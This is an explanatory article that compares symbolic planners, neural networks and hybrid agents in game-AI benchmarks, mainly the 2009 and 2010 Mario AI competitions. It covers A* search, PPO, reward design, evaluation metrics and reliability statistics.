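# Symbolic and neural agents compared in video games, from the Mario AI competition to the NetHack Challenge

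## How games are used to compare planners and learned agents

Researchers have long used video games to test artificial intelligence. A game needs only an ordinary computer, follows fixed rules and usually keeps its own score, so it is easy to set two programs the same task and compare them. Since 2009 researchers have used competitions and benchmarks to compare two kinds of program. One kind follows rules that a person wrote or searches through possible moves. The other kind is neural networks, which learn to play from practice or from recordings of other players. Most of the contests use either Super Mario Bros. or NetHack. In Super Mario Bros., Nintendo's 1985 platform game, the player runs and jumps from left to right, past enemies and over gaps, to reach the end of the level. NetHack, which dates from 1987, is set in a dungeon drawn in text characters. The dungeon is new in every game,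 and a character's death is permanent.

The result of such a contest depends on the two methods, what the organisers allow each program to use, and how they define success. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews famous matches between people and machines, from backgammon to the team game Dota 2, and concludes that no completely fair comparison of that kind is possible. The difficulty remains when both players are programs.

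### One jump in the vocabulary of the field

Suppose Mario is running to the right towards a gap in the ground. The *state* is everything the game needs to compute the next frame, including Mario's position and speed, the enemies and the clock. The *observation* is the part of the state that the player receives. In MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, a version of the game packaged for training experiments, the observation is the screen, supplied as 240 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 184,320 numbers. A single frame shows where Mario is but not how fast he is moving, which affects how far a jump carries him. So the observation can lack important information from the state even when nothing important is off the screen.

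An *action* is what the player does in one step. MO-Supermario has 256 actions, one for each combination of pressed and released buttons on the eight-button controller. Mario rises higher if the player holds the jump button longer, so what a human calls a jump is a series of actions, and releasing the button too early can ruin it.

The *reward* is a number that the agent (the program that plays) receives after each step. In PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the documentation of a training environment by Christian Kauten, it is the sum of three terms:

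$$r = v + c + d$$

Here $v$ is the distance Mario moved to the right, $c$ is a small penalty whenever the game clock ticks, and $d$ is −15 if Mario died and 0 otherwise. If Mario moves three pixels to the right per step in the air, the agent receives 3 per step, minus the occasional clock penalty. The penalty for falling into the gap cancels the reward from five such steps. The formula has no term for the flag, so finishing the level is rewarded only because the flag is to the right. Designers can express the same task with different rewards. *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) uses one point for each new stretch of 16 tiles and five points for winning in the same game.

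An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Researchers write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. A person can write a policy by hand, or a program can learn one.

### Three players at the same gap

A programmer might write this rule for crossing a gap: if Mario is on the ground and a gap begins within two tiles, hold right and jump until he has passed the far edge. The rule runs quickly and is easy to read, but it needs a description of the level in tiles, which the raw screen does not provide. It also fails in situations its author did not anticipate, such as an enemy standing on the landing spot.

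A planner works out the landing instead. It copies the current state into a *forward model*, a simulator that returns the next game state for a given state and action, and tries sequences of button presses there, such as jumping now with a short hold, jumping now with a longer hold, or running two more steps before jumping. It discards the sequences in which Mario falls, picks the best of the rest, plays its first action in the real game and repeats the process. The planner needs no training, and the width of the gap hardly matters because it computes each landing afresh. But with six useful button combinations, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, possible sequences of just ten steps, so practical planners use methods such as A* search, which examines the most promising sequences first.

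A trained network takes in the 184,320 numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each button combination. It learned about gaps during training and simulates nothing at the moment of the jump, so it is called *model-free*. It produces its output in about the same short time whatever is on the screen, but the output isn't guaranteed to be good at a gap unlike the ones it trained on.

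A *symbolic agent* chooses its actions by following explicit rules or written routines, or by searching over described game states, as a planner does. A *neural agent* chooses them with a trained network, and a *hybrid agent* divides its decisions between the two methods. The border between these categories is a matter of convention. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with separate prizes for symbolic and neural agents, in which an entry counted as neural if it made "substantial use" of a neural network. The prize for the best neural agent went to a hybrid called RAPH, which used a trained network to fight monsters and hand-written code to eat, explore and decide which skill takes over.

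### How a network learns to jump

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At first the network presses buttons mostly at random, and Mario falls into the gap. When he occasionally clears it, the reward that follows is higher, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led there more probable. Identifying those actions is difficult. If the agent presses jump slightly too late, the −15 arrives many steps later, when Mario is already below the screen. The algorithm therefore credits each action with the sum of the rewards that came after it and compares this sum with a second, learned estimate of what it would be from that situation. The difference is the *advantage* of the action, $A$.

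Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used way to turn advantages into a better policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternate between two phases: the current policy plays for a while, then the algorithm goes over that batch of play several times and adjusts the network. Going over the same batch repeatedly saves playing time, but it tempts the algorithm into changes far larger than the evidence supports. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the new and the old probability of each action taken, and maximizes the average of

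$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Say the old policy pressed jump at a certain distance from the gap with probability 0.10 and it went well. The objective improves as that probability rises to 0.12, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain from this batch. If the jump went badly, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. Then the policy plays again and supplies fresh evidence. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The negative figure comes from one task, where training without the limit left the policy much worse than random.

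*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded play, which removes the need for trial and error, or at least for a hand-made reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the recorded button press from each frame. In adversarial forms, as Arimura and colleagues explain, a second network is trained to distinguish the agent's play from the recordings, and the agent earns reward when its play is hard to distinguish. Both forms train the agent to resemble the recorded player, but an agent can match the recording on most frames and still miss the button press needed to clear a gap.

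### Conditions that can decide a comparison

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be unequal, including input, output, experience, knowledge and computing power. Six conditions matter most when programs play against each other.

A planner of the kind described above can take part only if it has *access to a forward model*. Arimura and colleagues write that a fast one is "something that most games do not give you". Canaan and colleagues compare a forward model to spare boards on which a chess player could try out lines during a match, which tournaments forbid. Forward models also help more in some games than in others. Mario's next jump follows from his position and the buttons pressed, but in NetHack the model would have to estimate chance events and the contents of unexplored rooms, unless its designers gave it access to this hidden information.

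The form of the observation can give one side a large advantage. A list of tiles with the gap marked is a much easier starting point than pixels. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in private matches when it could see every visible part of the map at once. Its developers then made it move a camera as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. A single match cannot prove that the camera made the difference, but the developers evidently thought the earlier setup needed changing.

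*Thinking time per step* matters mostly to planners, because a network of fixed size cannot use extra time. A crude search gains little from it. With six button combinations to try at every step, doubling the time lets an exhaustive search look less than half a step further ahead. Better search methods gain more.

Both symbolic and neural agents use human knowledge. This is obvious in written rules, but RAPH's fighting network also used hand-made features of the map and the monsters, and every reward function reflects somebody's opinion about what good play is. Canaan and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Marcus, who counted AlphaGo Zero as a hybrid because people had supplied its tree search, even though the program learned Go entirely from games against itself.

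The training budget can reverse a ranking even when the methods stay the same. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other learning algorithms on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO came first in 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, in 18. By average reward over the last hundred episodes, ACER came first in 28 and PPO in 19. PPO learned faster, but ACER more often finished with the higher score, so stopping training early would have put PPO ahead.

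The last question is *whether the test levels are new*. If a game behaves identically every time, an agent can pass by memorizing a sequence of presses, without reacting to the gap. One remedy is to make the controller unreliable with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, so a memorized sequence soon goes wrong. A stronger remedy is to test on a *held-out level*, one the agent did not meet in training. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) rebuilt the game's opening level and compared four learning algorithms on versions of it, which is a fair way to rank the algorithms on that level. Arimura and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out levels, because a good result on familiar levels may only be overfitting, meaning skill that does not extend beyond the training levels.

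### Four things that can count as success

Kauten's environment provides Mario's score, his horizontal position, whether he has reached the flag, and how many lives he has left. These correspond to four different claims about an agent. *Score* is the points the game awards, and an agent can collect many of them before falling into the gap. *Distance* is how far the agent got. *Completion* is reaching the goal. *Safe completion*, the strictest, is reaching the goal without losing a life, so an agent that falls twice and finishes on its last life has completed the level but not safely.

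People substitute one measure for another because the measures often rise and fall together. In NetHack, where players call winning *ascension*, winning human games average 6.98 million points, according to Hambro and colleagues. But a player can win with as little as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. Ponnock and Ho report the share of games won separately from reward. A method that learns from complete games (Monte Carlo) won 94.9%, and a deep Q-network, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, won 76.4%. They attribute the Monte Carlo agent's higher win rate to its tendency to collect intermediate rewards along winning paths, although one might have expected the most direct route to win more often.

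Metric names can be misleading. Arimura and colleagues use "completion" to mean the greatest progress over ten attempts, which is a distance in the terms used above. They count a level as won if any of the ten attempts reaches the goal, and they state that this does not measure single-run success. The best-of-ten win rate can be much higher than the single-run rate. An agent with a 10% chance of winning each level on any one attempt would win about 65% of levels under a best-of-ten rule, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

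### Reliability over many hazards

Safe completion is hard because chances of survival multiply. An agent that survives each hazard with probability 0.99 survives 50 independent hazards with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

To finish such a level 99 times in 100, an agent must fail at no more than roughly one hazard in 5,000. NetHack requires a much lower error rate because a winning game lasts hundreds of thousands of steps. Even with a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal error at each step, an agent would survive the first 100,000 steps only about 37% of the time.

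The formula assumes that all hazards are equally dangerous and independent, but real levels don't fully meet either assumption. If an agent always clears 49 gaps in a level but dies half the time at the fiftieth, its average survival per gap is still 0.99, yet it finishes only 50% of its runs. Differences between levels can instead raise the completion rate above the formula's prediction. If survival per gap is perfect on half the levels and 0.98 on the other half, the average is again 0.99, but the agent finishes about 68% of its runs. An average failure rate per hazard therefore cannot replace a count of finished runs.

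A perfect record in testing raises the opposite problem: how bad could the agent still be? If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound,

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the approximation is good once $n$ passes about 30. With any failure rate above the bound, a clean record of that length would turn up less than one time in twenty. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient comes to harm, and they warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

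| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The two formulas together imply that an agent that has cleared 100 gaps in a row may still fail at 2.95% of gaps, and at that rate it would survive a level of 50 gaps only 22% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it finishes such levels 99 times in 100, a tester would need to see it clear about 15,000 gaps in a row, with each gap an independent trial. If the game and the policy both behave identically on every run, a thousand repetitions of one level count as a single trial.

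## The 2009 Mario AI Competition

Julian Togelius and Sergey Karakovskiy, two game AI researchers, ran the first Mario AI Competition in the summer of 2009. Entrants submitted agents to play a free imitation of Super Mario Bros. on unseen levels. Shortly before the first deadline, Boyer (2009), in *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, quoted the organisers as wanting to compare methods "based on learning techniques such as artificial evolution" with "those that are completely hand-coded". The organisers scored the entries twice, first for the IEEE Games Innovation Conference (ICE-GIC) in London in August and then for the IEEE Symposium on Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG) in Milan in September.

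### From a free game to a benchmark

The game was Infinite Mario Bros., which Markus Persson, later the creator of Minecraft, wrote in Java and released with its source code. It generates its own levels, and a difficulty setting controls what they contain. Claessens (2012) describes the settings in *Mario AI*, an account of his own agent for the competition. The easiest levels have no gaps and only two kinds of enemy. Harder levels add gaps, flying enemies and bullets. Mario starts in his strongest form, in which he can throw fireballs. The first hit from an enemy takes away that power, the second makes him small, and the third kills him. Falling into a gap kills him at once.

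Before the competition, Togelius, Karakovskiy and two colleagues had used the game to train neural networks by artificial evolution. This method starts with a population of random networks, then repeatedly keeps the best players and makes slightly altered copies of them. *Super Mario Evolution* (Togelius, Karakovskiy and colleagues, 2009) reported that the networks easily learned to clear individual levels of low difficulty, but had trouble with unfamiliar levels and with using a larger view of their surroundings. The competition let anyone attempt the same problem.

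The organisers rewrote the game's central loop to make it usable as a test. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, by Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, lists two changes that mattered a great deal for planners. The organisers made the timing optional, so the game could run several thousand times faster than normal, and they removed all randomness, so pressing the same buttons in the same state always led to the same next state.

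The game advanced in steps of 40 milliseconds. At each step the agent received a grid of 22 by 22 cells centred on Mario, which showed the terrain and the enemies, and a few other facts, such as Mario's current form. The agent then chose a combination of five buttons: left, right, down, jump and speed. These allow 32 combinations, although many are redundant because left and right cancel out when pressed together. The grid showed only what was on screen, and it rounded each enemy's position to the nearest cell, which is 16 pixels wide.

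An agent's score was the total distance it covered over a set of levels. The organisers drew the random seed that generated the levels only after the deadline, so nobody could tune an agent to those levels.

### How A* search works

The agents that dominated the competition all used A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm from 1968 for finding the cheapest route from a start to a goal. It treats a problem as a set of nodes connected by moves, each of which has a cost. For every node $n$ that it discovers, it computes

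$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the route from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. This estimate is the *heuristic*. The sum $f(n)$ is therefore a guess at the total cost of a route that passes through $n$. Claessens sets out the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Put the start node on the open list, which holds the nodes that the search has discovered but not yet explored.
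2. Take the node with the lowest $f$ off the open list. If it is the goal, stop and trace the route back to the start.
3. Otherwise move the node to the closed list, generate every node that one move can reach from it, compute their values of $f$ and add them to the open list. If the search already knows one of them by a more expensive route, keep the cheaper route.
4. Go back to step 2.

If $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost, A* returns the lowest-cost route. The cost of an unexplored route is then at least its $f$, so when the goal has the lowest $f$ on the list, no other route can have a lower cost.

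In a Mario problem small enough to solve by hand, Mario stands on tile 0 and must reach tile 5, the right edge of the screen. Tile 3 is a gap. A spiked enemy, which Mario cannot stomp on, occupies tile 4 through step 5 and is gone by step 6. Mario can only run one tile, which takes one step, or jump two tiles, which takes three steps. He never covers more than one tile per step, so the number of tiles left is a safe choice for $h$. Each node must record the time as well as the tile, because tile 4 is deadly at step 5 but harmless at step 6.

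| Node explored | g | h | f | Running leads to | Jumping leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 0, step 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Tile 1, step 1 (f = 5) | Tile 2, step 3 (f = 6) |
| Tile 1, step 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Tile 2, step 2 (f = 5) | The gap |
| Tile 2, step 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | The gap | The enemy |
| Tile 2, step 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | The gap | Tile 4, step 6 (f = 7) |
| Tile 4, step 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Tile 5, step 7 (f = 7) | Past the edge, step 9 (f = 9) |
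| Tile 5, step 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Goal reached | Goal reached |

The search tries running first because it has the lower $f$, but Mario dies whatever he does at tile 2. The search then returns to the jump from tile 0, which had been estimated to take one step longer. That jump delays Mario just long enough for the enemy to leave, and the final plan is jump, jump, run, which takes seven steps.

Suppose the agent had run out of time after the third row. The most promising node it had reached was tile 2 at step 2, so it would have started to run. Under these rules that first move is fatal, because every continuation from tile 1 ends in the gap or at the enemy. Exploring one more node would have changed the decision. A planner with a time limit can make this kind of mistake even when its simulation is perfect.

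### Baumgarten's agent

Robin Baumgarten, then at Imperial College London, applied A* to the game itself. The notes to his published code, *mario-astar-robinbaumgarten*, describe a search node as an action together with a copy of the world state. Each node is therefore a complete simulated moment of the game, including Mario's speed and the enemies. To compute what follows from a node, the program needs a forward model, which the competition did not supply. Baumgarten could build one from the game's own engine because the source code of Infinite Mario Bros. was public.

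Schäfer (2025), in *Comparing an A-Star and a Monte Carlo Tree Search based Agent*, rebuilt the agent for a newer version of the software and later checked his reconstruction against the original code. The agent searches for a path to the right edge of the screen, the furthest point it has information about. The edge moves with Mario, so the agent keeps replanning and never finishes a plan in the ordinary sense.

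The heuristic estimates how long Mario would take to reach the goal if he sprinted right with nothing in his way, so it depends on his speed as well as his position. In Schäfer's reconstruction, Mario covers about 10.9 pixels per step at full speed and loses about 88 pixels of progress when accelerating to that speed from a standstill. A sprinting Mario therefore gets the same value as one standing still about 88 pixels (five and a half tiles) further on, which strongly favors actions that keep him running.

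Running through an enemy would score well by this measure, so the program adds a large penalty to any state in which Mario gets hurt, and one five times as large if he dies. The penalty shrinks the later the harm comes, so if every path the agent has found leads to harm, it picks the one that postpones it and may find a safe path in the meantime.

The remaining difficulty is speed. Many sequences of buttons lead to almost the same place, so the program penalises a state that lies within two pixels of one it has already visited at nearly the same time. To avoid simulating states it may never need, it estimates Mario's next position and speed with a quick formula when it discovers a node, and runs the full simulation only when that node reaches the front of the queue. When time runs out, it returns the path to the best state found so far, or to the state furthest to the right if that one is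 much further along. It keeps its search tree for two frames and then starts a new one, so that it doesn't commit to a path that only looked promising at first. These shortcuts let the program decide within 40 milliseconds, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best route.

Baumgarten posted a video of the agent on the competition's mailing list on 5 August. When another entrant asked how it could dodge enemies so precisely using only the grid, Baumgarten (2009), in *My entry (Video)*, answered that it used their exact positions, "which I got by hacking the interface". He added that the organisers would soon provide these values officially. Exact positions mattered because the agent planned its jumps almost to the pixel, and rounding to a 16-pixel cell can misplace an enemy by several pixels. The interface did not give speeds either, so Baumgarten calculated them by comparing successive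 positions. He also needed a physics simulation that reproduced the game's friction and acceleration.

Togelius was impressed, and when he saw the video he realized he had forgotten to limit thinking time. He decided that entries had to run in real time or faster, and Baumgarten's agent was still slightly too slow. He also told the other entrants that the agent used information missing from the current interface, and that everyone had to work within the limits of the software for the final scoring. One entrant pointed out that Togelius had already promised to make that information available. The interface that Claessens described in 2012 included a list of exact enemy coordinates.

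### The results of the two phases

*The 2009 Mario AI Competition* (Togelius, Karakovskiy and Baumgarten, 2010) reports that three agents built on A*, by Baumgarten, Peter Lawford and Andy Sloane, took the first three places in both phases. Baumgarten, the winner, wrote the paper with the competition's organisers. In the CIG phase, each agent played 40 levels.

| Agent | Levels cleared out of 40 |
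|---|---|
| Baumgarten (A*) | 40 |
| Lawford (A*) | 40 |
| Sloane (A*) | 38 |
| Best rule-based agent | 11 |
| Best learned or evolved agent | 8 |
| Sergey Polikarpov's neural network | 3 |

Baumgarten's and Lawford's agents tied because both covered the full distance of all 40 levels. The first tie-breaker was the time left on the game clock, followed by the number of enemies killed and the form in which Mario finished. Baumgarten's agent won with 4,878 units of time left over the 40 levels, against 4,841 for Lawford's. Lawford's agent had killed more enemies, 421 to 373, and would have won if the organisers had put that criterion first. Claessens writes that computation time broke the tie, which conflicts with the organisers' account. The winner would probably have been the same, since Baumgarten's agent had used less computation time than Lawford's in August.

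The August phase is in some ways more informative, because the organisers included two reference agents of their own. One was a neural network they had evolved, which covered a distance of 7,805. The other only ran to the right and jumped as often as the game allowed. It covered 9,361, farther than the network and most of the entries.

The planners also spent far more time on each decision. Baumgarten's agent averaged 5.62 milliseconds per step, about 140 times as long as the evolved network, which took about 0.04. Lawford's agent averaged 6.99 and Sloane's 15.19. All four stayed well below the 40-millisecond limit.

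### Was it a victory for classic AI?

Togelius and colleagues saw the outcome as a "massive victory" for classic AI, the tradition of search and explicit rules, over the learning methods that many of the organisers' colleagues studied. The margin was too large to be luck, since a result of 38 levels against 8 would almost never happen if Sloane's agent and the best learned agent were equally good.

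Classic AI is too broad a category here, because it includes hand-written rules as well as A*. The best rule-based agent cleared 11 levels, only three more than the best learned or evolved one, and with 40 levels that difference could easily be chance. The large gap is between the A* agents and all the others, including the other classic ones. In the organisers' retrospective, Togelius and colleagues made the narrower and, on this evidence, more accurate claim that none of the learning entries "performed remotely as well as techniques based on search in state space".

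The A* agents tried out their moves in a copy of the game's engine, which the other agents did not use. Baumgarten's agent also used exact enemy positions where others used the grid, and the planners used computing time that a small network does not need. The contest was still reasonably fair, because these resources were available to every entrant. The engine's code was public, and the time limit was the same for everyone. However, the results do not show how much the search algorithm contributed and how much the simulator did, because the entries that used A* were also the ones that simulated the game. Separating the two would require testing A* with a poor simulator, or other methods with a good one.

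Schäfer's thesis compared a rebuilt A* agent with one using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out random continuations and extends the branches with the best average results. Both agents used the same forward model and the same 40-millisecond limit. On 50 generated levels in the style of the 2009 competition, each 3,120 units long, the A* agent reached an average distance of 2,563 and the basic Monte Carlo agent 2,896. Schäfer then prevented both from choosing plans that end above a gap, which raised the averages to 2,901 for A* and 3,050 for Monte Carlo. A planner that doesn't use A* can therefore do at least as well with the same forward model. This suggests that the forward model mattered more than A*, although the thesis tested no neural agent and no agent without a forward model.

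A simulator does not guarantee success either. Claessens built an A* agent that simulated the world and corrected the simulation at every step with the enemies' latest positions, but the agent's performance fell quickly on the higher difficulty settings. Much of the strength of Baumgarten's agent must have come from details such as its heuristic and its sparing use of simulations.

The learned entries may also have represented their methods poorly. The organisers' evolved network lost to an agent that ran and jumped regardless of what was ahead. Beating a network that weak is little evidence of how good a learned policy could become. The networks of 2009 were small, and their developers had little time. Model-free agents from 2026, trained on far more play, give a better idea of what learning can achieve in this game.

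The competition's publicity may also have reduced the number of entrants. Baumgarten's video received around a million views, and the organisers believe that it attracted attention but also discouraged some competitors. One person on the mailing list, who had downloaded the software about an hour earlier, watched the video and announced that he was giving up. Another said his rule-based agent had taken about four hours and 100 to 200 lines of code. Togelius urged them to stay, arguing that a single video showed only one stretch of one level. It is impossible to know how many people with promising learning methods never entered.

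In the planners' defence, Baumgarten's agent was quick to build. According to Business Insider's *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'*, it took a matter of days, and Togelius remembered being "a bit dismayed" that the problem had been solved so easily. The agent could clear every level, while a network evolved over many generations lost to constant jumping, so search was plainly the better choice for this task in 2009. That conclusion depends on the game being deterministic, simple to copy and fast to simulate, as Infinite Mario Bros. was. Baumgarten wrote on the mailing list that his agent would get into trouble if someone changed the game, for example by making the enemies behave differently, and that "learning algorithms excel" in such a situation. No phase of the competition, which varied the levels but kept the same rules, tested that claim.

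### How reliable is an agent that clears 40 levels?

Even a score of 40 out of 40 leaves room for failure. With the zero-failure formula, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

This bound applies to the average over the test's mix of difficulties. There is less evidence about the hardest levels alone. If ten of the 40 levels were among the hardest, the bound for those ten would be 25.9%.

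For the same reason, the results are weak evidence that the two perfect agents were better than Sloane's. Sloane's agent failed two of its 40 levels, and Baumgarten's failed none. If the two were equally reliable and the failures fell at random, one agent would have both failures about half the time.

The calculation also assumes that future levels come from the same generator and that the rest of the set-up stays the same. Before Schäfer added protection against gaps, his reconstruction of the agent covered an average of 82% of a level's length on generated levels like those of 2009. It ran off edges, or got stuck against walls while it kept trying to move right. The drop shows that a clean record under one set of conditions does not necessarily carry over to another. It does not prove that the 2009 agent was unreliable on its own levels, because Schäfer's version differs from the original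 in some details and his Mario starts small, so a single hit is fatal. The 2009 levels also had no dead ends. The organisers introduced these for 2010 after noticing that none of the agents could cope with them.

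## The 2010 Mario AI Championship

Two planners had cleared every level in the 2009 test, so Togelius and colleagues changed the level generator to produce dead ends, so that the levels would distinguish between the strongest agents. A dead end starts at a fork, for example where Mario can run under or over a long platform. Both routes look open, but one ends at a wall. If Mario takes that one, he has to go back to the fork and try the other.

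The contest also grew in 2010, running at three conferences and adding a learning track that let agents practise on a level before the organisers scored them. The original competition became the "gameplay track".

### Why dead ends defeat a search

The 2009 A* agents planned a route to the right edge of the screen, using an estimate of the remaining time that ignored obstacles. This estimate was badly wrong in dead ends, because the positions that looked closest to the goal were the ones against the wall.

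Suppose Mario is standing against the wall at the end of a covered passage. The way forward is over the roof, so he must first walk back out. In each step he can move one tile left, move one tile right or jump on the spot. The search ranks each position by $f$, the number of steps taken so far plus the number of tiles remaining to the right edge. Jumping on the spot raises $f$ by 1, because it uses a step without getting Mario closer. Moving left raises $f$ by 2, because it uses a step and adds a tile to the remaining distance. Moving right leaves $f$ unchanged.

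Walking out of a passage $d$ tiles deep therefore raises $f$ by $2d$. A* explores the lowest $f$ first, so before it gets Mario out, it has to explore every path inside the passage that raises $f$ by less than $2d$. If the passage is one tile deep, there are only two such paths, standing at the wall and jumping there once. The number of paths grows quickly with depth.

| Depth of the passage in tiles | Paths that come before the way out | Distinct combinations of tile and time |
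|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 62 | 12 |
| 5 | 2,573 | 30 |
| 8 | 985,185 | 72 |

The last column gives the number of situations left if the search detects when two paths lead to the same tile at the same time. With this check, even the deepest passage in the table is easy. The check helps much less in the real game, because two paths rarely lead to exactly the same position, speed and height. The real game also has more choices per step. Schäfer counts 12 useful button combinations, and at full speed Mario needs at least 12 steps to cover eight tiles, which allows $12^{12}$, or about 8.9 trillion, button sequences. Baumgarten's 2009 agent penalised near-duplicate states, which reduces the work, but it started a new search every two frames. A search that short can easily end with Mario still pressed against the wall, and the next one starts from almost the same place.

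More computing time would not solve the whole problem, because the agent's view is also limited. *Evolutionary Behavior Tree Approaches for Navigating Platform Games* (Nicolau, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2010 observation as a 21 by 21 grid of cells centred on Mario. He can therefore see ten cells ahead, a distance he covers in about 0.6 seconds at full speed. If the wall is further away than that when he reaches the fork, he cannot find out by searching which route is blocked.

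The organisers disqualified agents that exceeded the 40-millisecond time limit. Nicolau and colleagues, two of whom had entered the championship, say the limit applied to every action, while Claessens says it applied to the average. Standard A* is poorly suited to either rule, since it returns nothing until it has found a complete path. Claessens discusses a variant, Time-Bounded A*, which pauses at every step to carry out the most promising move and then resumes the same search. This variant can also lead the agent back towards the start when there is no way forward. Claessens considered it for his own agent but chose standard A*.

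### The gameplay results at three conferences

Karakovskiy and Togelius (2012) published the results in *The Mario AI Benchmark and Competitions*. The A* agent won the first event, at EvoStar, with 634,468 points. CyberNeuron, a neural network by Sergey Polikarpov, scored 301,775. Polikarpov's network had cleared only three of 40 levels in 2009.

At the second event, the IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence (WCCI), CyberNeuron won with 1,637,935 points against 1,537,834 for the A* agent. The A* agent was disqualified 312 times, so each disqualification must have ended a single run rather than excluded the whole entry.

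The scores can be compared only within an event. The A* agent's total more than doubled between EvoStar and WCCI, even though it fell from first place to second. Togelius and colleagues later acknowledged confusion about which software version and settings each event used. It is also unclear why CyberNeuron overtook A*. The network may have improved between the two events, or the second set of levels may have been harder for a planner.

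The result at WCCI was also close enough to depend on the time limit. The A* agent lost by 100,101 points, so an average of 321 more points from each disqualified run would have closed the gap. For comparison, finishing a level was worth 1,024 points under the weights that Claessens lists for 2012. An A* agent that cut its searches short might therefore have won, but it would still have had to deal with dead ends, where a quick decision could send Mario into a wall.

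The third event was at the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG) in August. REALM, a hybrid agent by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon of the University of Southern Maine, won with no disqualifications, while the A* agent had 271. If each disqualification ended a different level, and none of those levels counted as cleared, A* must have played at least 334 levels, including the 63 it cleared. Claessens's figure of 40 levels for the competition cannot apply to this event, since REALM alone cleared more than twice that many.

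| Agent at CIG | Levels cleared | Highest possible share, given at least 334 levels |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 94 | 28% |
| CyberNeuron | 82 | 25% |
| A* | 63 | 19% |

By this count, the champion failed at least seven in ten levels. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because Nicolau and colleagues found that the generator's levels ranged from very easy to physically impossible, even at the same difficulty setting. REALM's 12-level lead over CyberNeuron is small enough that it could be due to which levels were drawn. Its 31-level lead over A* is harder to explain by chance, but A* was disqualified on 271 levels and would have overtaken REALM by clearing 32 of them.

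An agent could also score highly without completing levels. With the 2012 weights, it earned up to 4,096 points for distance and 1,024 for finishing, plus smaller amounts for kills, collected items and time left. An agent that died just before the end of every level would therefore collect about 80% of the points available for distance and finishing.

### How REALM divided the work

REALM uses rules to decide what Mario should do next and A* to work out which buttons to press. Bojarski and Congdon (2010) tested two versions of the agent. The second, which chose among more abstract actions, tended to play better overall, although the first had a steeper learning curve. In both versions, evolved rules quickly overtook handwritten ones.

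According to a TU Berlin course page, the second version of the agent checks seven conditions at each decision, such as Mario's current size, and compares the results with a table of 20 rules. It picks the rule that fits best or, if several fit equally well, the one with the highest priority. The rule specifies one of four abstract actions, which sets a target position. A* then searches for a path to that target, using one grid of obstacles and one of enemies.

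REALM plans no further than the length of a jump and chooses again shortly afterwards, without simulating how the enemies will move. This takes much less computing time. A nearby target also keeps the search small, which probably explains why the agent had no disqualifications. The approach is less precise, however, and REALM made more mistakes than the 2009 planner and did not time every jump to the pixel.

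Bojarski and Congdon used artificial evolution to find the rules. In each of 1,000 generations, they started with five rule sets, made 45 altered copies, tested them on 12 levels and kept the best five. The fitness score combined distance travelled, whether Mario won, his final form and the time left. They stopped the process before submitting the agent, so its rules were fixed in the gameplay track.

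REALM counts as a hybrid because evolution produced its rules, while people wrote its search and abstract actions. It has no neural network, and a person can read the rules. REALM's evolved rules made the high-level choices, whereas hand-written code made them in RAPH, the later NetHack hybrid.

Much of REALM's final strength came from improving its hand-written actions, and evolution does not deserve most of the credit for its win. According to the TU Berlin page, the evolved rules improved sharply in the first generations and hardly at all afterwards. In tests by REALM's developers, which did not yet include dead ends, the A* agent still played considerably better. REALM won because long searches hurt an agent's performance on the new levels more than imprecise play did.

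Later experiments by Nicolau and colleagues show more clearly what each part of a hybrid contributes. The researchers evolved *behaviour trees*, blocks of conditions and actions that an agent checks in a fixed order of priority. Some trees handled all of Mario's movement, while others dealt mainly with enemies and left navigation to A*. The researchers tested the trees on 20 unseen sets of ten levels, using the 2010 software.

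| Agent | Average score per set of ten levels |
|---|---|
| Fixed routine that runs right and jumps | 21,790 |
| Best evolved trees without A* | 26,629 |
| A* navigation without evolved reactions | 31,174 |
| Best evolved trees with A* | 42,617 |

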